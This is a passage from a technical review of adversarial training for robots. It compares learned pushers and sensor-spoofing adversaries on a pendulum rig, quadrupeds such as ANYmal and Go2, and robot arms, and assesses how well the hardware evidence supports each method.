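Here *r* is the reward, *s* and *s′* are the states before and after the action, γ discounts later rewards and α is the step size. If *A* is positive, the action becomes more likely. Gu and colleagues' version, AR-A3C, adds a second actor and critic for the adversary, which learn from −*r* by the same rule.

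In AR-A3C, the protagonist and adversary both learn from every batch, rather than taking turns as in RARL. Gu and colleagues say this can halve the number of runs, which matters on a physical robot. They also capped the adversary's torque, tuning the cap by hand until the protagonist met meaningful opposition but could still reach its usual performance.

Besides pushing against the protagonist, the adversary sometimes pushed in the same direction, so that the rod reached the top too fast and fell down the other side.

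Most of the training still took place in simulation. The policy trained for 1,500 episodes in the MuJoCo simulator and then for 300 on the rig, apparently with the adversary's motor active. Gu and colleagues chose this order because training from scratch on the hardware was hard. After 300 episodes of training from scratch, the pendulum began to spin so wildly that they had to limit its speed. The motors became very hot after half an hour of continuous running, so the team fitted cooling packs.

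The comparison policy used plain A3C, with the adversary's motor attached but set to zero torque so that both policies faced the same friction. On the unmodified pendulum, the two performed about equally. Gu and colleagues then fixed weights of 20, 40, 60 and 80 grams to the end of the rod. As the weight grew, plain A3C soon stopped working, while AR-A3C earned much higher rewards on average. If the rod pivots at one end, adding 80 grams to the other raises its resistance to turning by nearly 90%.

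They also used the adversary's motor to simulate a sudden impact. AR-A3C recovered quickly, while plain A3C spun for a long time before it got back upright. This test favours AR-A3C because it had trained against torques from that same motor. The results with added weights are better evidence because neither policy had trained with those weights.

Gu and colleagues show all of these hardware results as plots and give no numbers or trial counts in the text, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. They also include no policy trained with random torques from the second motor, which would have required only another training run.

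The success is hard to extend to other robots. A pendulum moves about one axis, so the adversary's motor can imitate any error in its modeled mass or friction, up to the torque cap. A quadruped has many joints and a free-floating body, so no single motor can imitate every possible error in its model. The experiment also doesn't show how much the 300 hardware episodes contributed, because the tests don't include a policy trained only in simulation.

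### A quadruped that limits its own opponent

Kobayashi (2024), in *LiRA* ("light-robust adversary"), trained a quadruped against an adversary without any simulation of the robot. The robot, Stella, weighs roughly 15 kilograms and already has a programmed gait. It learns only to adjust its stride length and leg stiffness, both forwards and sideways, 20 times a second.

The stiffness is that of a virtual spring. Software computes each foot's position as if a spring and a damper connected the foot to its planned path, so a force measured on the leg shifts the foot. The adversary changes that measurement by at most 150 newtons, about the robot's weight, and the legs on the ground give way as though something were pushing the robot horizontally. A steady 150 newtons would shift the foot 15 centimetres at the softest setting, 1,000 newtons per metre, and half as far at the stiffest.

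The learning is model-based. A network learns to predict the next state and reward, and a planner chooses actions by comparing 256 candidate sequences of 12 steps each. Unlike RARL's adversary, LiRA's tries to make the robot's next state hard to predict.

Left alone, such an adversary would push as hard as it could. LiRA restrains it by training two versions of the predictor, one that receives the adversary's force *d* as an input and one that doesn't. The gap between them shows how badly an unseen push spoils the prediction, and LiRA sets a tolerance ρ for it:

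$$\ln p(s', r \mid s, a, d) - \ln p(s', r \mid s, a) \le \rho$$

Kobayashi used ρ = 1.5. In terms of probability, knowing the push may make what actually happened at most about 4.5 times as likely. A weight λ between 0 and 1 enforces the limit within the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\lambda \ln p_\theta(s', r \mid s, a) - (1-\lambda)\ln p_\theta(s', r \mid s, a, d) - \beta\, D(\phi)\big]$$

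The predictor's parameters are θ and the adversary's are φ. *D* measures how far the adversary's forces are from mild random noise, and β sets the size of the penalty for that distance. When the gap exceeds the tolerance, λ rises towards 1. The middle term, which rewards the adversary for making predictions worse, then shrinks towards zero, and the last term pushes the adversary's forces back towards noise. When the gap is small, λ falls and the adversary grows stronger.

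On the quadruped, λ also depends on the robot's state. At the end of training, λ was still close to 1 in a cluster of states that Kobayashi interprets as the robot losing its balance, where motion is hard to predict. Weak attacks in those states protect the hardware, but they also give the robot the least practice at recovering when it is about to fall.

Training lasted 160 episodes of up to 30 seconds each, or 80 minutes. The forces stayed near the noise level for the first half, then grew unevenly. Kobayashi tested the model at three points by applying periodic virtual forces.

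| Training time | Force of about 30 newtons | Force of about 150 newtons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | Strides unrelated to the force; test ended early | Strides unrelated to the force; test ended early |
| 40 minutes | Stiffened its legs and stood in place | Softened its legs but tried to stay put, and lost its balance |
| 80 minutes | Stood almost in place, with slight backward steps | Softened its legs and walked in the direction of the force |

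The return rose from 682 at 40 minutes to 703 at 80, a gain of only 3% that hardly reflects the change in behaviour. In another demonstration, a person pulled the robot in four directions and it walked with each pull. The virtual force used in training moves the legs without anything touching the body, so even training on the real robot left a gap between the simulated push and an actual one. The demonstration suggests that this gap was small for gentle pulls, although Kobayashi gives no measured forces for them.

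The 40-minute model had trained almost entirely under mild noise, so it is the closest comparison to a robot trained without an adversary. But the 80-minute model had trained on twice as much data as well as under stronger forces, and Kobayashi ran no other method on the robot. He argues that mild noise would teach the robot nothing about responding to a push and that an unrestrained adversary would topple it. The second claim is convincing, since an excessive force during debugging had already tipped the robot over and damaged its frame. He could have tested the first safely with another 80 minutes of training under mild noise.

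In simulation, Kobayashi compared the three approaches on a worm-like robot, using 12 models per condition. LiRA had the best combined score for performance and robustness in all three versions of the task, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

The experiment also took much longer than the nominal 80 minutes. The control loop ran slower than planned, so data collection took almost two hours, and network updates between episodes, resets and motor cooling brought the total to over six hours. When Kobayashi extended training to 120 minutes, the adversary became more aggressive and the robot fell more often, because λ rose too slowly to restrain the adversary. He suspects that the worst cases were too rare in the stored data to influence the updates. This failure under longer training is a serious limitation for a method meant to let robots keep learning while they work.

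### Attacks on real arms

Recent work with adversaries on hardware has gone back to robot arms, which can't fall over. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) trains an adversary directly on a real arm against a large pretrained policy that works from three camera views and a written instruction. The adversary receives the policy's internal summary of the scene, a list of 2,048 numbers, and adjusts the next four movements. A limit set for each task keeps the adjustments small, and the robot's safety limits apply to the adjusted movements.

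The trained adversary scores each moment of a task by how much a small error at that point would raise the chance of failure. These scores show where a policy is fragile and could help engineers decide where to collect more demonstrations, but they don't by themselves make the policy more robust.

Other researchers look for failures without causing them on the robot. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) runs a policy only under normal conditions and uses those runs to predict how it would perform under abnormal ones.

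## How did quadrupeds trained against a learned pusher perform outside simulation?

Most teams keep the adversary in the simulator and put only the finished policy on the robot, which avoids the falls, hot motors and slow data collection of hardware training. Long, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* with two commercial quadrupeds, the Unitree Aliengo and A1. With their policy, the robot walked on real stairs and an oily floor while people kicked and pulled it. The team compared their method with other training methods only in simulation.

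### The trouble with random pushes

According to Long and colleagues, simulated training for legged robots usually applies random pushes of 0 to 30 newtons. When they raised the upper limit to 100 newtons, training collapsed. Raising the limit gradually from 0 to 100 newtons prevented the collapse, but the resulting policy still performed worse than one trained with their method. They suspect that both the direction and the size of random pushes become too easy to handle late in training.

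Their alternative is a disturber, a neural network that receives the robot's state at every control step and outputs a three-dimensional force, which is capped at 100 newtons and applied at the robot's centre of mass. The disturber does not alter sensor readings or commands, unlike the attacks that Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used against a real quadruped's controller in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*.

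### A price on every newton

Long and colleagues split the walking reward into two groups. Task rewards measure how closely the robot's forward and turning speeds match the commanded ones. With the weights used for the Aliengo, they add up to at most 1.5. Auxiliary rewards favour smooth, economical movement within the limits of the joints. The cost of a moment is the task reward the robot missed:

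$$C = R^{\text{task}}_{\max} - R^{\text{task}}$$

The disturber earns more when the cost is high and pays for the force it uses:

$$\max_{d}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma_2^{\,t}\big(C(s_t)-\eta\,\|d(s_t)\|\big)\Big]$$

Here *d*(*s*) is the force chosen in state *s*, ‖*d*‖ is its size, and η is the penalty per newton. The discount γ₂ reduces the weight of later costs. In the first version of the paper, Long and colleagues set it to 0.8, so a cost ten steps ahead counts about a tenth as much as an immediate one. The disturber therefore learns to trip the robot right away and gains little from setting up a fall several seconds later.

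This disturber's reward includes a penalty for force, whereas the RARL adversary's force is restricted only by a fixed limit. The disturber loses reward for a hard push that the robot absorbs easily and gains reward for a light push at a vulnerable moment.

### The H-infinity constraint

The walking policy learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Like A3C on the pendulum rig, it estimates an advantage *A* for every action and makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. It learns from recordings of the old policy, which become a poor guide if the new one moves far from it. PPO limits the size of each change by clipping the ratio *q* between the new and old probabilities of an action:

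$$L^{\text{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(qA,\;\mathrm{clip}(q,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

With ε at 0.2, for example, the objective stops rewarding the network once a good action is 1.2 times as likely as before.

Long and colleagues add a constraint to this objective, borrowed from H-infinity control. That theory judges a controller by its worst ratio of error *z* to disturbance *w*:

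$$\|T\|_\infty = \sup_{w\neq 0}\frac{\|z\|}{\|w\|}$$

The controller with the smallest possible ratio is usually too hard to find, so engineers choose an acceptable ratio η and look for a controller that stays below it. For the quadruped, the cost takes the place of the error and the disturber's force takes the place of the disturbance. The policy should then satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\eta\,\|d(s_t)\| - C(s_t)\big] > 0$$

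so that the lost reward stays below η for every newton of push. Long and colleagues consider it impractical to demand this at every instant from a controller that acts many times a second. They relax it with a second network, which estimates *V*(*s*), the cost still to come from state *s*:

$$L^{H}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta\,\|d(s_t)\| - C(s_t) + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big] > 0$$

If the policy moves the robot into a better state, *V* falls and the constraint loosens for that step, but it tightens if the robot ends up in a worse state.

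Every training round updates the policy, the disturber and two numbers:

$$\pi \leftarrow \arg\max_\pi\; L^{\text{PPO}}(\pi) + \lambda L^{H}(\pi)$$

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \alpha L^{H}(\pi), \qquad \eta \leftarrow 0.9\,\eta + 0.1\,\frac{\sum_t C_t}{\sum_t \|d_t\|}$$

The multiplier λ sets how much the constraint counts against ordinary walking reward, and α is its step size. λ rises when the policy violates the constraint and falls when the policy satisfies it. The value of η drifts towards the ratio of cost to force in the latest round.

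An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Let η be 0.01, and suppose the disturber tries two pushes.

- An 80-newton push arrives while the robot's feet are well planted. The robot earns a task reward of 0.8 out of 1.5, so the cost is 0.7. The force costs the disturber 0.01 × 80 = 0.8, which leaves it with −0.1.
- A 20-newton sideways push arrives as two feet leave the ground. The task reward is 1.1 and the cost 0.4. The force costs 0.2, which leaves the disturber with +0.2.

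The disturber learns to prefer the lighter push. The first push satisfies the simple constraint by 0.1 and the second violates it by 0.2, so the average margin is −0.05 and λ rises. If the policy recovers its balance after the second push and the expected future cost drops from 2.0 to 1.7, the relaxed constraint adds the 0.3 difference to the margin, and that step passes. Dividing the average cost of 0.55 by the average force of 50 newtons gives 0.011, and η moves from 0.01 to 0.0101.

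### What the bound guarantees

Long and colleagues prove that the relaxed constraint still limits the cost in the long run. Suppose that in every state the policy visits,

$$C(s_t) - \eta\,\|d(s_t)\| < \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big]$$

Adding this up over *T* steps cancels every *V* on the right except the first and the last. The first is finite and the last can't be negative, so the total on the right never exceeds a fixed number. Divided by *T*, that bound shrinks to zero as the run gets longer, so over a long run the average cost stays within η times the average force. Control theorists call this kind of inequality a dissipation inequality, and a related constraint appears in adversarial training for drones.

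The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that the robot is robust to any push. It assumes that the inequality holds in every state, whereas training enforces it only on average over a batch of recordings. It also concerns only the forces of the disturber used in training. Long and colleagues describe the result as a limit on the damage from any external force, but this can't be literally true for very small forces, because at zero newtons the robot would have to follow its commands perfectly.

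η follows whatever ratio the policy achieves rather than being chosen in advance, so if the disturber finds a more damaging push, η rises and the limit on the policy loosens. This probably helps keep the two networks in balance, since it penalizes force more heavily just when force is most effective. But the bound is a weak safety specification, because it describes how the policy did in the simulator and can't be carried over to a real robot without measurements there.

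### Four policies on simulated rough ground

Long and colleagues trained four policies for 5,000 rounds each, on 4,096 simulated robots at once. The baseline followed *Hybrid Internal Model*, an earlier walking method by Long, Wang and colleagues that estimates friction and terrain from how the robot responds. The baseline was trained with random pushes whose upper limit grew to 100 newtons. The other three policies were the full method and two versions of it, each with one part removed. The grasping and pendulum experiments lacked a control like this baseline, which was trained with random disturbances under the same force limit.

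In every test, Long and colleagues commanded the robot to walk forwards at 1 metre per second over slopes, stairs or blocks of different heights. They repeated each test 32 times and plotted the average speed with a 95% confidence interval.

The first test applied random forces of up to 100 newtons throughout the walk, as in the baseline's training. The full method matched the baseline on slopes and did somewhat better on stairs and broken ground, though in the first version of the paper the two tied on broken ground. The policy trained against the disturber without the constraint failed immediately on every terrain.

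The other two tests were harder. One applied a 150-newton shove in a random direction for half a second, every four seconds. In the other, Long and colleagues froze each policy and trained a new disturber against it from scratch for 500 rounds, so that the disturber was fitted to that policy's weaknesses.

| Policy | Pushes in training | Constraint | 150 N shoves | New disturber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
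| Full method | Learned | Yes | Followed the command most closely | Withstood many attacks |
| No constraint | Learned | No | Hardly moved forward | Failed at the first attack |
| No disturber | Random | Yes | Worse than the baseline | Failed at the first attack |
| Baseline | Random | No | Less precise than the full method | Failed at the first attack |

The first version of the paper reports that, under shoves, a learned adversary without the constraint did far worse than random pushing, and the constraint without a learned adversary also did worse. Only the combination helped, so the study supports adversarial training only when it includes the constraint.

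Testing against new disturbers is fairer than replaying an opponent that one policy has already faced, which was the weakness of the attack on the D'Claw hand. The test still favors the full method, which had trained for 5,000 rounds against disturbers produced by the same procedure, while the baseline had never faced any. The 150-newton shoves are a more neutral test because no policy had trained at that force.

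The confidence intervals describe only the variation between 32 runs of a trained policy. Long and colleagues appear to have trained one policy per variant, so the intervals don't show how much the results would vary if the same method were trained again. That variation can be large, as the spread among Laux and colleagues' disentangling policies showed. The results appear as curves, so a reader can see which policy did better but can't easily tell by how much.

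### Walking on two legs

Long and colleagues trained a simulated A1 to walk on its hind legs, a task with less margin for error. Training took 10,000 rounds, and they limited both the learned and the random pushes to 50 newtons. In each 20-second test, the robot received a 0.2-second push of 100 to 150 newtons every 5 seconds, either along its direction of travel or from the side. Over 32 runs per condition, the policy trained against the learned pusher fell far less often than the baseline.

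The first version of the paper also includes a vertical push test, which the conference version omits. In that test, the policy trained against the learned disturber did better than the baseline except at 140 newtons, where the baseline fell less. Long and colleagues suggest that such a force may lift the light A1 off the ground.

The first version also reports that the disturber never pushed with more than 30 newtons during this training, while the random pushes averaged 50. (That average makes sense for a range of 0 to 50 only if the range applied to each direction separately.) The policy trained against the lighter pushes coped better with pushes of 100 newtons or more. Long and colleagues conclude that choosing forces well matters more than making them large.

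That may be right, but another possible explanation is that the random pushes were too strong for a robot balancing on two legs. A baseline with random pushes of up to 30 newtons might have done better than the one they used. They didn't train one, so the test can't separate the benefit of aiming a push from the benefit of keeping it small.

### What the real robots did

Long and colleagues then put the policy trained with forces of up to 100 newtons on a real Aliengo, with no further training. Their pictures and videos show the robot

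- climbing stairs while someone pushes its legs or kicks it,
- sprinting with forces on its trunk,
- jumping down from a high platform while someone pulls it, and from a second platform that gives way under its feet,
- crossing a slippery surface under random pulls, and
- walking on slopes while people push its trunk and legs and kick it.

The A1 stood on its hind legs while a 3-kilogram object struck it and people pushed it at random.

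The videos show that the policies transfer zero-shot to both robots, which worked on often difficult ground and stayed up through real disturbances. Some of these were of a kind the disturber could not have produced, because people pulled the robot by its legs and the disturber acted only on the centre of mass.

The real-robot tests don't establish that the learned disturber helped. Long and colleagues don't report running the baseline on either robot, although it was trained for the same Aliengo on the same terrains. They also don't report the force of any kick or pull, or the number of attempts or falls. Their training also randomised friction, motor strength and delays, with friction as low as 0.2, and this may explain the walk over the slippery surface better than the disturber does. In the first version of the paper, they describe the real-robot experiments as showing "qualitatively"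 how robust the policy is. In the abstract published with the conference paper, they omit that word and include the real-world deployment among the tests that verify the method's robustness.

The missing experiment would not have been hard. It needed the baseline policy, which already existed, and a cheap way to measure a pull.

### Pulls with a measured force

In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) at Princeton University gave quadrupeds a safety filter, software that lets the robot follow any task policy but overrides actions that would lead to a fall. They trained the filter's safety policy in simulation against an adversary that could apply worst-case pushes and imitate errors in the simulator.

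The trained adversary goes on working after deployment. Before the robot carries out an action, the filter simulates a short match from the state that action would lead to, with the safety policy on one side and the adversary on the other. The outcome of a match of *H* steps is

$$J = \max_{\tau \le H}\;\min\Big\{\ell(x_\tau),\;\min_{s\le\tau} g(x_s)\Big\}$$

where *g* becomes negative when the robot falls and ℓ is at least zero once it has reached a stable stance. *J* is therefore negative if the robot falls before it can stand safely, and also if it never reaches a safe stance in time. In either case the filter rejects the action and the safety policy takes over. Simulating one match is enough in principle, because a strategy that beats the worst opponent beats all the others. In practice the learned adversary is only an approximation of the worst opponent, so a robot may still meet a push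 that the simulated match did not contain.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the filter on two different real quadrupeds, with people tugging on them and with terrain that the simulator didn't include. They report that it protected the robots better than the alternatives.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured the force of the tugs in *MAGICS*. They trained two safety policies for a Unitree Go2, each for 1.5 million steps in simulation against an adversary that could tug with up to 50 newtons. The baseline used ISAACS, an earlier method from the same group, in which the networks take turns learning and each update ignores how the others will respond. MAGICS treats training as a game in which the critic, which estimates how safe each state is, moves first and accounts for how the safety policy and the adversary will react. The adversary learns faster than the safety policy, so that the policy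 always faces a well-prepared opponent. Wang and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a stable solution if it starts close enough to one.

A person tugged the real Go2 from different angles while the researchers recorded the force. The MAGICS policy kept the robot up for the whole 25-second test, under tugs that peaked above 120 newtons. The ISAACS policy failed under a weaker pull.

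This test is better evidence than a video of a kick because the comparison policy ran on the same robot and the force is quantified. The force was also more than twice the limit used in training, which is encouraging because the D'Claw policy lost nearly all its protection once the attack went slightly past that policy's training limit. The two cases aren't strictly comparable, because a person's tug peaks for a moment and follows no strategy for toppling the robot, while the attack on the claw came from a trained adversary.

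Wang and colleagues plot one test per policy and don't report the number of trials. The person pulling couldn't apply the same force twice, and would have known which policy was running unless someone hid it. The more basic limitation is that both policies trained against a learned adversary, so the test supports one way of training the quadruped and its adversary over another. It didn't include a quadruped trained with random tugs of up to 50 newtons, which would have shown whether the adversary was needed.

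A similar later study, *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), tested a Go2 quadruped in simulation against a trained disturbance that was not bound by the limits of a human arm. Without a safety filter, the robot avoided falling too low in only 16% of runs. With the new filter, it stayed safe in all 50 runs and kept walking forwards. An older type of filter kept it safe only by preventing useful progress.

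### Hardware tests from other lines of work

Quadrupeds trained in other ways have also withstood measured forces. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) uses a mixture of experts, a network made up of specialised sub-networks. The real robot stayed up under steady sideways pulls of 25 to 40 newtons and sudden ones of 85 to 100 newtons, while established baselines almost always lost their balance. In *SAC-Loco*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained one policy to give way to a push and another to recover from pushes too strong for that, with a learned critic to switch between them. They report that the combination keeps a quadruped safe under a wide range of external forces.

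The mixture-of-experts results give a rough scale for the 120 newtons in the MAGICS test, but they don't rank the methods because the two groups used different pulls. A pull of a given peak force is harder to resist if it lasts longer, comes from the side or catches the robot in mid-step. The mixture-of-experts results also weaken any argument that surviving a hard shove shows a quadruped was trained against a learned pusher. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) compared a learned walking policy with the controller built into a Unitree Go1, and tested resistance to disturbance by kicking the robot's trunk three times, harder each time.

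*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) compared five methods, including its own new one, on a physical Go2. All five were trained with the same domain randomization. The robot played an attack-and-defence game against a person, in which the attacker had to reach a line before time ran out. Two of the rival methods stayed safe in only 30% to 60% of their attacking trials. A third broke the safety rules in every attacking trial. It broke none in its defensive trials, but only because it crossed the field passively without challenging the person. Counting falls can mislead in the same way when a robot has learned to stand still, so a fair test of a pushed quadruped also has to measure how well it follows commands.

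## Do attacks found in simulation topple a real quadruped, and does retraining help?

Shi and colleagues at ETH Zurich used a learned adversary to feed false signals into the software of a real ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs about 50 kilograms. The attack toppled the robot on flat ground by combining misleading speed commands with errors of at most 3 degrees in its estimate of its own tilt. After retraining in simulation against a learned adversary, the robot withstood errors of up to 5 degrees.

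### The controllers and the limits on the attack

Shi and colleagues attacked two walking policies. They used one, a small open-source network they call the "didactic policy", in simulation to show how the method works. It walks without sensing the terrain, and its 48 inputs cover the commanded velocity, the direction of gravity, the body's velocity and the state of the twelve joints.

The other, called the Miki policy, is much harder to topple. It has 341 inputs, 208 of them height measurements of the surrounding ground, and a memory of earlier moments. The winning team used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robot competition run by the US military's research agency, and it rarely fails in the field.

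The adversary is a separate network that receives the same observations as the policy it attacks. It can change the commanded velocity by up to 0.5 metres per second forwards or sideways, and the commanded turning speed by up to 0.5 radians per second. It can also falsify the robot's estimate of its orientation, or apply forces that the policy can't observe. Forces on the base simulate pushes and extra load, and forces on the feet simulate stumbling and slipping.

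These limits come from field experience. The adversary can't change the joint readings, because modern joint sensors are almost exact. Orientation estimates are much less accurate. When ANYmal walked across a flat indoor floor, motion capture showed that its orientation estimate was wrong by almost 3 degrees at times.

For attacks on the Miki policy, each false value can also change by no more than a tenth of its maximum per control step of 0.02 seconds, so a false command needs at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to its limit. An error of 3 degrees changes the sideways part of the network's gravity reading by only about 0.05, on a scale where 1 means the robot is lying on its side.

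### A reward for falls

In RARL, the adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's. Shi and colleagues tried this, and the robot didn't fall. The walking reward includes penalties for missing the commanded speed and for straining the motors, and these penalties add to the adversary's reward for as long as the robot stays up. A fall ends the run, so the adversary learned to make the robot walk badly instead of knocking it over.

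In *Learning Agile Locomotion via Adversarial Training*, Tang, Tan and Harada (2020) simulated a game in which a quadruped chased a simple escaping robot. When the escaping robot received the negative of the chaser's reward, its reward was mostly negative, so it learned to run straight at the chaser to end the episode early. They rewarded it for distance instead.

Shi and colleagues' adversary loses a point for every step the robot survives, and earns or loses a little more depending on how close the robot is to failing:

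$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}} + r_t^{\text{aux}}\big)\Big] - \lambda \prod_i \|\theta^i\|_\infty$$

$$r^{\text{aux}} = c_1\, g_z + c_2\,(\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2) + c_3 \sum_j \max\Big(\frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\lim,j}} - 1,\;0\Big)$$

The term *g_z* is −1 when the robot stands level and rises as it tips. The ω terms are the body's roll and pitch speeds. Each τ is a joint's torque, which counts only when it exceeds that joint's limit. The three constants *c* weight these terms, and the last part of the upper formula keeps the attack smooth.

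Shi and colleagues removed parts of the reward to see which ones mattered.

| Adversary's reward | Training rounds to converge | Toppled the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 240 | Yes |
| Negative of the walking reward | 320 | No |
| No penalty for survival | 280 | No |
| No tilt or shaking terms | 650 | Yes |
| No torque term | 720 | Yes |

The penalty for survival is essential, and the other terms mainly make training faster. Changing their weights also changes how the robot fails. With other weights, the adversary made the robot's body hit one of its front legs or drove a knee motor past its torque limit.

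### Why the attack has to be smooth

Plain reinforcement learning found attacks that flipped rapidly between the largest allowed values, a pattern engineers call bang-bang control. Real estimation errors drift and seldom change sign quickly, so such attacks would reveal little about what might happen in the field.

The remedy is the penalty weighted by λ, which is the product of the infinity norms of the layers in the adversary's network. A layer's infinity norm is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one unit. The product is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input.

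Suppose three layers have norms of 4, 5 and 2 (invented numbers). Their product is 40, so an input change of at most 0.01 can change the output by at most 0.4. Halving each norm reduces the product to 5 and the largest possible output change to 0.05. A smaller product limits how sharply the attack can change, and training has to find an attack within that limit that still makes the robot fall.

The penalty limits how sharply the attack responds to the robot's state. If the robot starts to shake, the attack may still vary quickly, so the separate limit on its rate of change is also needed.

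### What random tests and people missed

Shi and colleagues compared the learned attack on the didactic policy with four standard tests: a constant push, a new random push every two seconds, the same random pushes at full strength, and a single impact. The learned adversary made the robot fall every time, while the standard tests didn't uncover the weakness.

A hundred volunteers with a background in robotics also competed to topple the simulated robot. Each had five minutes and used joysticks to push it with up to 100 newtons and to override its sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded. Their robots stayed up for 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.38 seconds under the learned adversary.

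To make the contest fairer, Shi and colleagues hid the joint readings from the adversary and let it act only five times a second. It still had a whole training run to practise in, which far outweighs either handicap. The contest does show that an engineer poking at a robot for a few minutes is unlikely to find its weak points, and many hardware videos record roughly that much testing.

Within the allowed ranges, the adversary could not topple a robot running the Miki policy with any one of false commands, false orientation or forces, but any two together succeeded. In simulation, an adversary that could see the ground also learned to turn the robot towards the edge of a staircase before knocking it over.

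Controllers without neural networks can have such weaknesses too. The same method toppled a simulated Unitree A1 running model predictive control, which plans each movement from equations instead of using a trained policy.

### Hardened on one side, open on the other

Shi and colleagues used the didactic policy to show what happens after a policy is trained against an attack. The simulated robot walked forwards at 0.4 metres per second while an adversary pushed its base with up to 100 newtons along each axis.

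1. They allowed the adversary to push sideways in one direction only. It learned to topple the robot.
2. They continued training the walking policy against that adversary, which made it more robust to those pushes.
3. They trained a new adversary that could push either way. It toppled the improved policy, mostly with pushes from the side that the earlier adversary couldn't use.

The outcome was partly due to the experiment's design, since the policy had encountered no learned pushes from the other side. In a more informative second experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a policy with random pushes only from the front and back, within 45 degrees of the direction of travel, which left it weak on both sides. The first learned adversary converged on pushes to one side. Retraining against it strengthened that side but left the other weak, which the next adversary exploited. After retraining against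 the second adversary too, the policy resisted pushes from both sides much better.

An adversary tends to settle on one successful strategy in each training run, even when the policy has several weaknesses. Retraining then fixes the weakness that the adversary used. Tang and colleagues describe how this can become a cycle. If an escapee dodges right, the robot learns to lean right, which makes dodging left a better strategy for the next escapee. When the robot learns to counter that, it may forget how to handle the earlier dodge.

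They dealt with this by keeping the old opponents. In each of three generations, they trained eight new escapees and added four to a growing pool, from which the chaser drew its opponents at random.

Simulated humanoids show a similar pattern. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, Gleave (2020) describes policies for two-player games, such as a penalty shootout, that lost to adversaries that mostly lay on the ground and flailed. Further training made a policy resist the adversary it had faced, but repeating the attack produced a new adversary that beat it by tripping it. Gleave considers the retrained policy somewhat more robust because the new adversary had to make physical contact. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw attackers repeatedly work around new defences when both sides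 were programs written by AI coding agents.

A fair test of a retrained policy therefore needs a new adversary, as in the simulated tests by Long and colleagues, and preferably several.

### Mixing attacks into ordinary training

To strengthen the Miki policy, Shi and colleagues resumed training from its existing networks with the same reward. They gave each simulated robot a 5% chance of facing the learned adversary, which could now use false commands, false orientation and forces. The other robots still faced the usual random disturbances.

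Only 5% of the robots face the adversary because it topples them easily, and if most robots faced it, the policy would learn an over-cautious gait. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about constant attacks and has its adversary strike only at selected moments. Gleave's retraining used an adversary in half of the games. Shi and colleagues don't report trying other shares, so 5% looks like a sensible choice, not a measured optimum.

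Retraining did not make the Miki policy overly conservative. On flat ground, rough ground, stairs and random stones, its average error in following the commanded speed changed by less than 0.01 metres per second. Average joint torque rose by less than half a newton-metre on flat ground and stairs, and fell by 1.76 newton-metres on rough ground.

A separate comparison in simulation covered three versions of a simpler policy. The first trained without random pushes, and the second trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. The third was the second version, trained further against learned attacks. A new adversary was trained against each version, and its force limit was lowered until the policy stayed up.

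The robot took the least force to topple when its policy was trained without random pushes. Training with random pushes raised the force needed, but an adversary limited to the same 100 newtons could still topple the robot. Retraining against learned attacks worked best, most clearly on uneven ground.

This is better evidence for learned adversaries than the original RARL experiments, because the retrained policy was compared with one that had trained with random forces of the same maximum size. But the retrained policy also had more training than the policies it was compared with, and Shi and colleagues describe no version that spent the same extra time on random pushes.

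### Three degrees of false tilt on the real ANYmal

For the hardware test, Shi and colleagues let the adversary alter only the commands and the orientation estimate. They left out force attacks because they couldn't reproduce the simulated forces accurately on the robot. They ran the same attack on the simulated and the real ANYmal, both under the original Miki policy, on flat ground for safety.

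| Largest orientation error | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | Stayed up | Stayed up |
| 3 degrees | Fell | Lost its balance; stopped before it hit the ground |

The simulator predicted both that the attack would work and roughly where it would stop working, which is a more demanding check than a single success. This suggests that the weakness is in the policy and isn't an artefact of the simulator's physics, at least for attacks that pass through the software.

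The 2-degree result is weaker than it looks because Shi and colleagues scaled down an attack designed for larger errors. An adversary trained from the start with a 2-degree limit might have found a different sequence that worked.

They also don't specify whether the adversary's network ran live on the robot, reacting to its movements, or they replayed a sequence recorded in simulation. A live attack can adjust if the real robot steps differently from the simulated one. If a fixed recording was enough, the simulator must have matched the robot very closely.

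The estimator's natural errors come close to 3 degrees and tend to grow on slippery or uneven ground. Shi and colleagues conclude that the risk of such a failure in normal use isn't negligible. But natural errors don't follow the most damaging sequence, and they seldom coincide with commands chosen to make them worse. The experiment shows how small an error can topple the robot, and it doesn't estimate how often such errors occur. The policy has always faced natural estimator errors in the field, and it rarely falls there.

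Someone could also cause the errors on purpose. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes how sound tuned to a gyroscope's resonant frequency can shift its readings. To repeat the learned adversary's attack, an intruder would have to shape the error from moment to moment and control the commands, which probably requires access to the robot's software.

### The retrained policy on the real robot

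Shi and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained policy and raised the limit on orientation error to 5 degrees, the largest error they considered realistic for an attack. The new adversaries failed, and on the real ANYmal the policy withstood the attack while an operator also disturbed the robot.

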